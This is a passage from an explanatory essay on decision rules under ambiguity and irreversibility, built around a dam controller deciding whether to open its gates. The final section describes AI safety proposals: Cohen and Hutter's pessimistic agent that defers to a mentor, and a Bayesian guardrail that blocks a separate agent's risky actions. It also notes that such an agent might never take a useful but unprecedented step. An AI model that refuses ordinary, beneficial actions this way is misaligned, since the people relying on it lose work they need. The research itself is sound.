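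Using data to set the range does not remove the difficulty. By the rule of three, engineers would get an upper bound of 0.03 from 100 openings without a death, and 0.02 from 150 quiet nights. But this dam has had only 40 quiet nights, which gives an upper bound of 0.072 and a worst case of 72, so maxmin would open the gates. A rule based on worst cases tends to favour the option with the longer record, even if the other is safer. If the 0.03 reflects only a shortage of past openings, it is a weak reason to leave the dam at risk.

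A range can still be useful without a worst-case rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choices that are better under every probability being considered from those that are better only when judged by the worst case. If opening were better throughout both ranges, the engineers would not need to agree on exact numbers. Here, opening is better if the true chances are 0.02 and 0 but worse if they are 0 and 0.03, so the choice of rule matters.

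### Giving bad possibilities extra weight

Maxmin treats an unlikely worst case in the same way as a likely one. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, propose a less extreme rule. The decision-maker assigns a weight μ to each possible probability π and ranks options by

E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

In the model of Klibanoff and colleagues, the decision-maker calculates the expected utility under each possible probability distribution π, transforms it with an increasing function φ, and averages the results using the weights μ. If φ is a straight line, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If φ bends so that bad results count more than proportionally, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues see it as a main advantage of their model that it separates beliefs (μ) from attitudes (φ).

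For the dam, suppose that the chance of failure is either 0.02, with a weight of 1/4, or practically zero. The chance of deaths downstream is either 0.03, with a weight of 1/60, or practically zero. These weights give averages of 0.005 and 0.0005, the same as the best guesses. A simple way to penalise bad possibilities is to raise each expected loss to a power k before averaging, then take the kth root to return to the original units:

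| Power k | Leave shut | Open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (expected loss) | 5 | 1.5 | Open |
| 2 | 10 | 4.1 | Open |
| 6 | 15.9 | 15.7 | Open |
| 7 | 16.4 | 17.3 | Leave shut |
| Very large (worst case) | 20 | 31 | Leave shut |

The controller keeps the gates shut only if it is extremely averse to ambiguity. With k at 7, an expected loss of 20 counts as more than a million times as bad as a loss of 2.7. The table makes it easier to see that maxmin implies an unusual attitude to ambiguity in this case. However, the method needs weights for the possible probabilities, and the engineers were already unsure about those.

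### Minimax regret

Another rule compares each option with what would have been best if the true chances had been known. The difference is the regret, and the decision-maker picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest:

minimise over f the maximum over P in C of [L_P(f) − min over g of L_P(g)],

where L_P(f) is the expected loss of f under P. At the ends of the ranges, this gives:

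| Chance of dam failure | Chance of deaths downstream | Loss, shut | Loss, open | Regret, shut | Regret, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 20 | 31 | 0 | 11 |

The largest regret is 19 for leaving the gates shut and 31 for opening them, so the controller leaves them shut, as under maxmin. But the two rules can disagree. If the engineers learned that the chance of dam failure was at least 0.015, leaving the gates shut would lose at least 15. The largest regret for opening them would then fall from 31 to 16, which is less than 19, so the controller would open them. Under maxmin the controller would still leave them shut, because the worst cases would still be 20 for leaving them shut and 31 for opening them.

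Minimax regret has its own weakness, which is that adding an option the controller rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose that, in this second case, somebody remembers an old spillway that could also release the water, with an expected loss anywhere from 5 to 50. Because the spillway might turn out better than opening the gates, the largest regret for opening them rises to 26. The largest regret is still 19 for leaving them shut and is 49 for the spillway, so the controller now leaves the gates shut. This violates the condition that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when others are taken away, which Stewart (2024) describes as central to the theory of choice in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

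### More confidence for higher stakes

Maxmin uses the same range of probabilities for small decisions and large ones. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, argues that the range should grow with the stakes. In Hill's example, a regional governor must decide whether to approve a factory whose fumes would damage crops if the wind carried them to nearby farms. The experts disagree somewhat, but a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 seems representative, and the governor approves the factory. The project then falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that pollen reaches the other farms is the same, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger.

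In a stylised version with money, the governor knows for certain only that the chance of harm is no more than 1%:

| Project | Gain if all goes well | Loss if not | Expected value at 1 in 100,000 | Expected value at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | $10,000 | $1 million | $9,990 | −$100 |
| Modified maize | $10 million | $1 billion | $9.99 million | −$100,000 |

Multiplying every gain and loss by 1,000 cannot change the decision under expected utility or maxmin, so a governor who follows either rule would have to approve both the factory and the maize or reject both. But Hill thinks it is reasonable to rely on the experts' estimate for the factory and not for the maize.

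His rule starts with a series of nested sets of probabilities. A narrow set contains the values the experts consider most plausible, and each wider set allows for more doubt. A function D, which Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient, chooses a set according to the stakes. In the version he studies most closely, the stakes of an option are its worst possible outcome, and its value is the maxmin formula with the chosen set:

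V(f) = min over P in D(f) of E_P[u(f)].

With some invented ranges, the results for the dam might be:

| Confidence required | Highest chance of dam failure | Highest chance of deaths downstream | Worst loss, shut | Worst loss, open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.006 | 0.001 | 6 | 2 | Open |
| Medium | 0.010 | 0.006 | 10 | 7 | Open |
| High | 0.020 | 0.030 | 20 | 31 | Leave shut |

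A controller might therefore open the gates of a small farm dam but keep those of a large one shut, even if the probabilities are the same. Higher stakes do not always favour inaction, however. If the engineers had known more about opening the gates than about the wall, the last row could have favoured opening them.

The rule allows a sensible division of labour, in which experts supply the ranges and the public or its representatives decide how much confidence each level of stakes requires. Hill suggests that statistical confidence intervals could serve as the ranges. In his example, the interval for the probability that a reactor part fails reaches 0.0005 at the 95% level and 0.00065 at the 99% level. Like the intervals from a simulator, these cover only random error, so a flaw in the argument could put the true value far outside both.

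Someone could also exploit the rule by dividing a large decision into small ones. A developer could apply for 1,000 factories one at a time, all upwind of the same farms, and the governor would approve each one, even though together they would carry the same risk as the maize. To prevent this, the governor would have to measure the combined stakes of all the applications.

### Refusing free information

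Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that rules like these lead to choices that a rational person would find embarrassing (*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, published the next year as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*). Most of their examples use Ellsberg's urn, where someone who follows maxmin values the red-or-yellow bet at 6.67 and the black-or-yellow bet at 3.33. Now suppose this person will learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If it is yellow, both bets win. If it is not, they must choose between black and red. The chance of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3, so they choose black. They end up with the black-or-yellow bet, which they valued less at the start.

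A person who does not foresee switching bets can lose money for nothing. Even if the black-or-yellow bet is free, they will pay a small fee to choose after hearing whether the ball is yellow, because they plan to bet on red. When the ball turns out not to be yellow, they switch to black, so they have paid for a bet they could have had for free. A person who foresees the switch will refuse the information, and would even pay not to hear it.

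The same thing can happen at the dam. Leaving aside the deaths downstream, suppose the engineers know the overall chance of failure is 0.0008, so the gates should stay shut. They also have an old gauge that reads "high" on half of all nights. They know the wall fails at only one of the gauge's two readings, but the manual is lost and nobody remembers which.

| What the controller knows | Possible chance of failure | Worst loss, shut | Loss, open | Maxmin choice |
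|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not looked at the gauge | 0.0008 | 0.8 | 1 | Leave shut |
| Gauge reads "high" | 0 or 0.0016 | 1.6 | 1 | Open |
| Gauge reads "low" | 0 or 0.0016 | 1.6 | 1 | Open |

A controller that looks at the gauge will open the gates and ruin the farmland whatever the reading, so by its own standards it is better off not looking. The smooth rule with a power of 2 also opens the gates after either reading, because the loss from leaving them shut rises from 0.8 to 1.13. An expected-utility controller that assigned equal weight to both explanations would keep the probability at 0.0008 and leave the gates shut. Minimax regret, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave out of their critique, also keeps them shut in all three rows.

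One solution is to stick to the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this can make a person's choice depend on money they have already spent. In their example, two people learn that the ball is not yellow and face the same choice between betting on red and betting on black. The one who earlier paid 3 to add a prize for yellow bets on red, while the one who did not pay bets on black.

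In Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*'s view, these results reflect a trade-off that was already well known. A decision-maker cannot have all three of the following:

- complete freedom in how to treat ambiguity
- choices that depend only on what can still happen
- a guarantee of carrying out earlier plans

Siniscalchi agrees that it is irrational to pay for something one could have had for free. But he thinks people who refuse information do so only because they expect to change their minds, not because they are averse to it. They would accept it if they could commit to a plan first.

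This reply works fairly well for an automated controller, since engineers can program it to leave the gates shut whatever the gauge reads. But they would have to notice the problem in advance, and when the time came the controller would be acting against its own decision rule. The most popular solution in economics puts a condition on the set of probabilities instead. For the dam, this would mean allowing an overall chance of failure of up to 0.0016 from the start. The gates would then open with or without the gauge. This is consistent, but only because the calculation leaves out the fact that the overall chance is 0.0008.

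*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling* replies that many of the criticisms do not apply to several newer models. Hill (2019), in *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, proposes that people who receive new information should keep the conditional beliefs in which they are more confident and give up only the others. That could help at the dam only if the engineers were more confident in one explanation of the gauge than in the other. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that their opponents identified a real weakness in the standard method, which does not explain where reasonable beliefs come from.

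### Does precaution forbid every option?

Laws and treaties often apply the precautionary principle to uncertain dangers. A well-known version, the Wingspread Statement of 1998, recommends precautions against threats to health or the environment even when science has not fully established cause and effect. Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that strong versions like this one offer no guidance, because regulation, inaction and everything in between can create risks. At the dam, the principle forbids both leaving the gates shut, since the dam might fail, and opening them, since the water might kill people.

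Sunstein thinks the principle seems helpful only because people look at some risks and neglect others. They notice losses more than missed benefits, and dangers that come to mind easily more than familiar ones. They also tend to believe nature is benign and forget that regulations have side effects. The dam example was much easier when the only danger it included was that the wall might fail.

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that this objection defeats many versions of the principle. Requiring a minimum level of evidence for a danger does not help if the evidence that the precaution is dangerous also meets that level. He proposes two requirements instead. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

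Steel argues, for example, that climate change could be catastrophic, while an effective carbon tax would not be, since it would reduce the world's economic output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. The precautionary principle therefore recommends the tax without also forbidding it. A review of Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he does not define a catastrophe clearly enough to compare an economic one with a medical one.

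Suppose the engineers adopt a version that forbids any choice with more than a 0.001 chance of killing people. Their best guesses put that chance at 0.005 if the gates stay shut and 0.0005 if they are opened, so the rule forbids leaving them shut and allows opening them. If the engineers use the top of each range instead, the rule forbids both choices, so it cannot consistently recommend opening the gates. Evacuating the people downstream first, if there is time, might be allowed under either set of estimates. Steel's reply shows that precaution need not contradict itself, but precaution may still leave the controller without an answer in the hardest cases.

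### Precaution and small risks

A strict precautionary rule would accept any sacrifice to reduce the chance of disaster by even a tiny amount. Most defenders of the principle want to avoid this, but *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves that the two obvious ways to do so both create problems under fairly weak assumptions.

The first is to ignore small differences in the chance of disaster. Suppose that the controller ignores differences below 0.001 and has three settings for the gates:

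| Setting | Chance of disaster | Loss of farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Wide open | 0.0020 | 3 |
| Half open | 0.0028 | 2 |
| Slightly open | 0.0036 | 1 |

The controller prefers half open to wide open because the danger differs by only 0.0008 and less farmland is lost. It prefers slightly open to half open for the same reason. But it prefers wide open to slightly open, because a difference of 0.0016 is too large to ignore. Whichever setting it chooses, it prefers another, so someone could charge it a small fee for each switch indefinitely. The expected losses are 5 for wide open, 4.8 for half open and 4.6 for slightly open, so a controller that minimised expected loss would choose slightly open.

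A second rule is to ignore any chance of disaster below a fixed cutoff, such as 0.001. If each of ten dams has a 0.0009 chance of failing, an official who considers them one at a time will ignore the danger at every dam. An official who considers them together will find a chance of about 0.009 that at least one fails, which is nine times the cutoff. Stefánsson concludes that a planner using this rule would have to evaluate every policy at once, which is impossible in practice. Expected losses do not have this problem because they can be calculated separately and added up.

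Martin Peterson published the first results of this kind in 2006. Some defenders of the principle replied that his results did not apply to the cases that matter most, in which nobody can compare the probabilities or the values of the outcomes. Stewart has since proved similar results that hold even when many of these comparisons are impossible. One shows that a strict rule that treats two options as equally acceptable whenever they are equally likely to cause a disaster conflicts with the idea that, other things being equal, it is better to make a lesser harm less likely. Stewart admits that a defender might stop treating such options as equally acceptable, since two ways of opening the gates could be equally dangerous to people while one ruined far more farmland.

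None of these proofs shows that precaution is irrational, because each depends on conditions that a defender of precaution can reject. According to Stefánsson, Steel interprets the results this way, as a list of the principles that a defender has to give up.

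## What changes when an action cannot be undone?

The rules in the previous section treat the dam as a single choice between opening the gates and leaving them shut, but the controller can also wait and decide later. It can leave the gates shut now and still open them in an hour, but once it opens them, closing them again will not bring back the farmland. Opening now therefore gives up the chance to use anything the controller might learn in the meantime. Economists call the value of keeping that chance "option value".

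### The two-period argument

The idea comes from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. According to Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Arrow and Fisher's example was a redwood forest that an authority could either preserve or open to logging.

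Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the argument in its simplest form. There are two periods, and the authority will learn something, θ, before the second one begins. B₁(1) is the first-period benefit if it logs at once, and B₁(0) is the benefit if it does not. B₂(1, θ) and B₂(0, θ) are the second-period benefits with the forest gone and with the forest still standing. Logging at once is worth

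V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

An authority that waits will know θ when it chooses again, so it can pick whichever is better:

V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

A planner who ignores the prospect of learning compares averages instead, and values waiting at only

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The option value is the difference between the last two:

E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

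It is never negative. For every θ, the larger of the two benefits is at least as large as either one, so its average is at least as large as either average.

Some invented second-period benefits show the size of the effect:

| What the authority learns | Chance | Forest kept | Forest logged | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forest is precious | 1/2 | 18 | 10 | 18 |
| The forest is ordinary | 1/2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
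| Average | | 9 | 10 | 14 |

Logging has the higher average value, 10 against 9, so a planner who ignored learning would log at once for any first-period profit. But waiting is worth 14, so the option value is 4, and logging at once makes sense only if it earns more than that in the first period. These figures are plain averages, so this threshold applies even to someone neutral about risk. Henry proves that such a person will take irreversible steps too often if they replace uncertain benefits with averages.

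Business economists have a similar theory about when a firm should build a factory, and Fisher argues that the two option values are the same. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning from the net advantage of waiting. If logging a forest now would earn 3 immediately and is worth 13 in total, while waiting is worth 14, the net advantage of waiting is only 1, although the value of learning, given that the forest is still there, is 4. The decision depends on the net advantage, which can be negative in an emergency.

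### Waiting for the gauge

Opening the gates now causes a loss of 1, and never opening them causes an expected loss of 5. Suppose that a gauge will show in an hour whether the dam will fail tonight. If the controller waits, the reading will almost always show that the dam is safe, and the farmland can be saved. But the dam could fail before the reading arrives.

| Share of tonight's risk in the next hour | Expected loss, open now | Expected loss, wait for the gauge | Better choice |
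|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.005 | Wait |
| A tenth | 1 | 0.5 | Wait |
| A fifth | 1 | 1.0 | About even |
| Half | 1 | 2.5 | Open now |

The 0.005 in the first row is the cost of opening the gates on the one night in 200 when the gauge shows danger. It is small enough to ignore. If s is the share of the risk that falls within the hour, waiting costs about s × p × L, and opening now is better when

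p > C / (s × L).

This is the usual action threshold divided by s, the share of the risk that falls in the next hour. If s is a tenth, the threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.01, so a forecast of 0.005 no longer justifies opening at once. If s is a half, the threshold is 0.002, and the same forecast does justify it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the same rule for firms, which should commit to an investment only when delay costs more than the information gained by waiting is worth.

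A less reliable gauge can change the best choice, depending on which mistakes it makes. Suppose a tenth of the risk falls within the hour. If the gauge wrongly shows danger on one safe night in five, the expected loss from waiting is 0.7, and waiting is still best. If it misses one in five later failures, the expected loss rises to 1.4, and the controller should open the gates now. Waiting is worthwhile only if the gauge misses no more than about 11% of later failures.

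The share s is also a forecast, and it is no easier to check than the 0.005. A controller cannot work out how much harm waiting risks without knowing when the dam is likely to fail.

### When the harm is irreversible too

In the forest example, waiting keeps both choices open, but at the dam it does so only while the wall stands. The damage from a dam failure would be at least as permanent as the damage to the farmland. Option value favours leaving the gates shut, but few people living below the dam would consider that cautious, because the dam could fail while the operators wait.

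Sunstein finds the same difficulty in climate policy. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions before the science is settled. But a country also cannot recover the money it spends on cutting them, so irreversibility is a reason to wait as well. Sunstein therefore weighs the losses on each side. He thinks the likely damage from climate change justifies spending more now.

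Waiting can also leave too little time for an action to work. Suppose the water takes three hours to fall to a safe level after the gates open, and half of tonight's risk comes in the fourth hour, when the storm peaks. Even if the next hour is quiet, waiting through it means the water will still be above a safe level at the peak. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 2.5, the same as if half the risk fell in the next hour. So s should be the share of the risk that acting now would prevent but acting later would not.

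Earthquake warnings give people only seconds to act. Alarm systems detect the first seismic waves and estimate how strongly the ground will shake farther away. Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings* describes a hypothetical earthquake in which an early alert gives up to 48 seconds of warning, while waiting until the earthquake's size is clearer leaves only 8. The later forecast is better, but it comes too late for a train that needs 30 seconds to slow down. In *The limits of earthquake early warning*, Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018) found that people willing to act when weak shaking is forecast get longer warnings on average than people who wait for a forecast of strong shaking.

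Acting on less evidence does not always gain time. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replayed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023, using three alert thresholds. Very close to the epicentre, alerts arrived at almost the same time with all three thresholds.

Uber's cars also waited one second for better information before emergency braking, and in Tempe that wait used up nearly all the time left to brake.

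### Information that would not change the decision

Waiting has option value only if the controller might learn something that changes what it does. Suppose there is no gauge, and the controller can only watch whether the dam survives the next hour, which carries a tenth of the night's risk. If the dam survives, the chance of failure during the rest of the night is about 0.0045, still far above the 0.001 threshold for opening the gates, so the controller opens them an hour late. Its expected loss is 0.5 from the hour of risk plus 1 for the farmland, or 1.5 in total, compared with 1 for opening at once.

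Another run of the simulator may be no more useful. If it could move the forecast only to 0.003 or 0.007, the gates should open either way, so the result would not change tonight's decision. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) has a similar result for a planner who can pave over farmland in stages. If the planner would stop paving after either of two kinds of bad news, a report that distinguishes between them has no effect on how much to pave now.

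Most of what happens while people wait cannot test a forecast about a rare emergency, which seriously limits the value of waiting. Leaving the gates shut tonight to see whether the forecast is right would raise the expected loss by about 4 compared with opening them. The controller would probably observe one more quiet night, but it would take about 660 to favour a failure rate of 0.0005 over 0.005 by 20 to 1. The gauge is useful because it measures this wall tonight. Anyone who proposes to wait until more is known should be able to name the measurement they expect and the reading that would change their mind.

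### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

For an all-or-nothing step, Epstein proves that better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. Anyone who would wait for an inaccurate gauge reading would also wait for an accurate one. But when people choose an amount, the prospect of learning does not always favour using less of something that cannot be replaced.

In Epstein's counterexample, a person divides their wealth between spending and saving over three periods. The promise of better information about investments has two opposing effects. It gives the person a reason to save more, because money already spent can't be invested once the information arrives. It also gives them a reason to save less, because better information improves their future prospects. Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, γ, the percentage by which the value of an extra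 unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. The person saves more if γ is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, apply this to a product that may turn out to be toxic. People consume c₁ of it now and c₂ later, and a fraction δ of the first amount stays in the environment. Each unit present in the second period does an unknown amount of damage x, which scientists will learn more about before people choose c₂. The aim is to maximise

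u(c₁) + E[max over c₂ of E[v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂))]],

where u and v are the utilities in the two periods and the inner average uses what the scientists have learned.

Better science lets people adjust c₂ to the danger, which makes them better off on average and less worried about using the product now. But it also makes their later exposure vary more, because they will consume a lot after good news and little after bad. People who save against an uncertain future will respond by using less now. Gollier and colleagues show that this second effect wins only if

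P > 2A,

where A = −v″/v′ is absolute risk aversion and P = −v‴/v″ is prudence, which measures how strongly someone saves against future risks. If γ is constant and consumption is c, then A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition again requires γ to be below 1.

They also simulated a case in which people cannot remove the product from the environment faster than it decays:

| γ | Effect of better information on use now, if removal is possible | Effect if removal is impossible |
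|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls from 10 to 4 | Falls from 10 to less than 2 |
| 1 | None | Falls once the information is good enough |
| 2 | Rises | Rises at first, dips slightly, then rises again |

Irreversibility pushes towards caution in every row, but in the last row it is not always strong enough. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so it is unclear which row describes real people. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the prospect of learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised, but finds that the effect fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

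This matters for decisions about how much of a risky activity to do while research continues. It doesn't affect the dam controller's choice between opening all the gates and waiting, because that choice is all-or-nothing and the controller minimises expected loss.

### Partial and reversible steps

The controller may not have to choose between opening everything and doing nothing. Suppose it can open one gate while it waits for the gauge, which ruins a tenth of the farmland and lowers the water a little:

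| Choice | Expected loss if a tenth of the risk is in the next hour | Expected loss if half is |
|---|---|---|
| Open all the gates now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for the gauge | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Open one gate and wait; it removes 90% of the hour's risk | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Open one gate and wait; it removes 50% of the hour's risk | 0.35 | 1.35 |

If opening one gate removes most of the risk, it is the best choice in both columns. If half the risk falls within the hour, opening one gate has to remove at least 64% of the risk to be better than opening all the gates. A partial step is therefore most useful when it gives most of the protection with a small part of the loss, and when it leaves time to get information that could change the decision. If protection rises only in proportion to the farmland lost and there is no gauge, a partial opening is worse than opening all the gates.

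Warning people reduces the loss from a dam failure rather than the chance of one. Suppose that deaths make up 850 of the 1,000 lost in a failure, and that evacuating the valley adds a loss of 0.1. Once everyone has left, the loss from a failure falls to 150, and the threshold for opening the gates rises to 1/150, or about 0.0067, which the forecast of 0.005 no longer reaches. Evacuating and leaving the gates shut has an expected loss of 0.85, which is less than the loss from opening them. The evacuation can also be undone, because people can go home in the morning.

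Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, measured how much cheap steps can achieve. They simulated 10 million earthquakes in California and an ideal alarm that knew the size of each one immediately. It still could not predict the shaking at a given place to better than about a factor of two. The table shows the results for someone whose equipment breaks in very strong shaking, if the damage costs 100 times as much as protecting it:

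| Act when the chance of damage is at least | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Preventable losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 70% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 79% | 80% |

The lowest threshold gives the best result, even though nearly four in five alerts are false. Under the rule from the first section, the threshold would be lower still, at 0.01. Suitable steps include slowing trains and putting down saws or chemicals, according to a US Geological Survey announcement. Minson and colleagues doubt that the alerts suit nuclear power stations, where an emergency shutdown costs more than $250 million.

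Slowing down is often the best reversible step for a car. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but about 14 metres from 15 metres per second. If the car slows down while it identifies an object, it needs less distance for a later emergency stop, and it can speed up again if the object is a plastic bag.

Reversible steps can still do harm. Slowing sharply on a freeway may cause a rear-end crash, and Waymo's cars blocked streets during the San Francisco blackout when many paused at once. People may also stop responding to warnings that keep proving false, though Minson and colleagues suggest that false earthquake alerts could serve as drills.

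### What counts as irreversible?

Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible in some sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working can never get the afternoon back. Many losses that people call irreversible can also be reversed with enough money and time, as when a cleared forest grows back. If so, calling a loss irreversible may do little more than express how bad it is.

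Researchers often leave the word "irreversible" undefined. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found 91 scientific papers that made substantial use of the idea, only about a quarter of which defined it. Some meant that a change could never be reversed, as with extinction. Others meant that it could not be reversed within a period people care about, which could be decades or thousands of years.

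The objection about degree is easy to meet, because option value does not need a sharp line. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* represents reversibility by a single number in a model of investment. The same can be done for the dam by supposing that farmers could recover some of their loss if the gauge showed that the gates could close again:

| Share of the farmland loss that farmers can recover | Expected loss, open now | Open now if the next hour holds more than this share of the risk |
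|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
| Half | 0.5 | 10% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2% |
| All | 0.005 | 0% |

The case for waiting is weaker when the damage is easier to repair. If farmers could recover all their losses, the controller should open the gates at the first sign of danger and close them after the reading.

Epstein's model also offers an answer to the objection about description, because it counts a step as irreversible if it removes choices from the next period, however the step is described. The controller cannot get back an hour spent with the gates shut, but if the dam is still standing, it has all the choices it had before. After an hour with the gates open, it can no longer save the farmland.

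Not every irreversible loss is important. Sunstein gives the example of a pulled wisdom tooth, which never grows back but calls for no special precautions. He also thinks option value misses part of what people mean when they mourn an extinct species, that it was unique and no amount of anything else could replace it. Assigning a loss of 1,000 to a dam failure measures drowned people and ruined buildings on one scale, and someone who rejects that scale will not accept the calculation about waiting either.

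Whether an action can be undone also depends on the time frame of the decision. Opening a gate that takes six hours to close is reversible for someone planning next year's harvest, but not for a controller that has one hour to decide.

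## What rules have AI developers and researchers proposed for such choices?

A controller with one hour to decide has to follow a rule that somebody wrote in advance. Some of the proposed rules come with mathematical guarantees. To see how they work, suppose that the dam controller has three theories about tonight's storm:

| Theory | Probability | Chance the dam fails if the gates stay shut | Chance that opening them kills people |
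|---|---|---|---|
| Sound wall | 90% | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Weak wall | 9% | 0.02 | 0 |
| People downstream | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

Opening the gates prevents a dam failure under all three theories but ruins the farmland, a loss of 1. A dam failure or deaths downstream would be a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 1.9 if the gates stay shut and 1.3 if they are opened, so a controller that minimised it would open them.

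### An agent that plans for the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that learns by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks its world-models, which are complete theories of how its surroundings respond to its actions, from most to least probable.
2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how pessimistic the agent is.
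3. It finds the plan with the best worst-case expected reward across the models it kept.
4. It decides whether to follow that plan or let a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action.

Step 3 is the maxmin rule discussed earlier, with β determining the range of probabilities. For the dam it gives:

| Pessimism β | Theories kept | Worst expected loss, shut | Worst expected loss, open | Choice |
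|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | Sound wall | 0.1 | 1 | Leave shut |
| 0.95 | Sound wall, weak wall | 20 | 1 | Open |
| 0.995 | All three | 20 | 31 | Leave shut |

As the level of pessimism, β, increases, the choice changes from keeping the gates shut to opening them, and then back to keeping them shut. A theory with a probability of 1% has no effect until β is high enough to include it, and then it determines the choice.

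To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, with the probabilities it assigns them. It then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent asks if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible reward.

The size of the margin matters in an emergency. Suppose the agent looks only one night ahead, and a good night is worth 1 and a disaster close to 0. Its worst-case value in the last row of the table is then about 0.98. If the margin is a random number between 0 and 2, as in Cohen and Hutter's example, the agent would ask for help at most 1% of the time.

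### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own plan does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the chance of its asking for help falls to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet and that a program of limited complexity could recognise. Let μ be the true world, and let μ_E be a world that is identical until E happens, after which every reward is zero. If the agent initially gives μ_E a probability of w(μ_E), then with probability at least

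1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E)

the agent never makes E happen for the first time, although the mentor might.

The proof relies on μ and μ_E making the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier evidence can favour one over the other. The probability the agent assigns to the true world, μ, can fall as it learns, but the chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100. The probability of μ_E rises and falls in proportion. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will therefore almost certainly always keep μ_E among its models. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks a different plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

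β may need to be very close to 1. If the agent initially gives μ_E a one-in-a-million chance, 99% assurance requires a β of 0.99999999. With a β of 0.95, the formula gives a negative number, which is no assurance. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose the first actions, so that the agent learns a good deal about the true world before it takes over.

The theorem is attractive because designers do not have to list the disasters they want to avoid. But it also applies to harmless and useful events. If nobody has ever opened the dam's gates, opening them is unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic controller will probably never do it on its own initiative. The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent will prevent a disaster caused by waiting. If the dam breaks while the gates are shut, every plan becomes worthless under μ_E and the agent calls the mentor, which is all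 the theorem requires.

The agent does better if it recognises that the flood itself is unprecedented. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would then also keep a model in which leaving the gates shut at this water level is fatal. Both choices would have a worst-case value of zero, so it would ask the mentor. Asking is sensible if the mentor is awake and knows more about floods than the agent.

Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments, and they say that nobody could compute the agent's choices unless its set of models were very simple. They prove that the agent can outperform its mentor in a toy example, where the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time. Their performance results set no limit on how long learning takes, so the agent might need more storms than will ever hit the dam.

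### A guardrail for another system

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks the actions of a separate agent. Before each action, the guardrail calculates an upper bound on the chance of harm and blocks the action if the bound is above a set limit.

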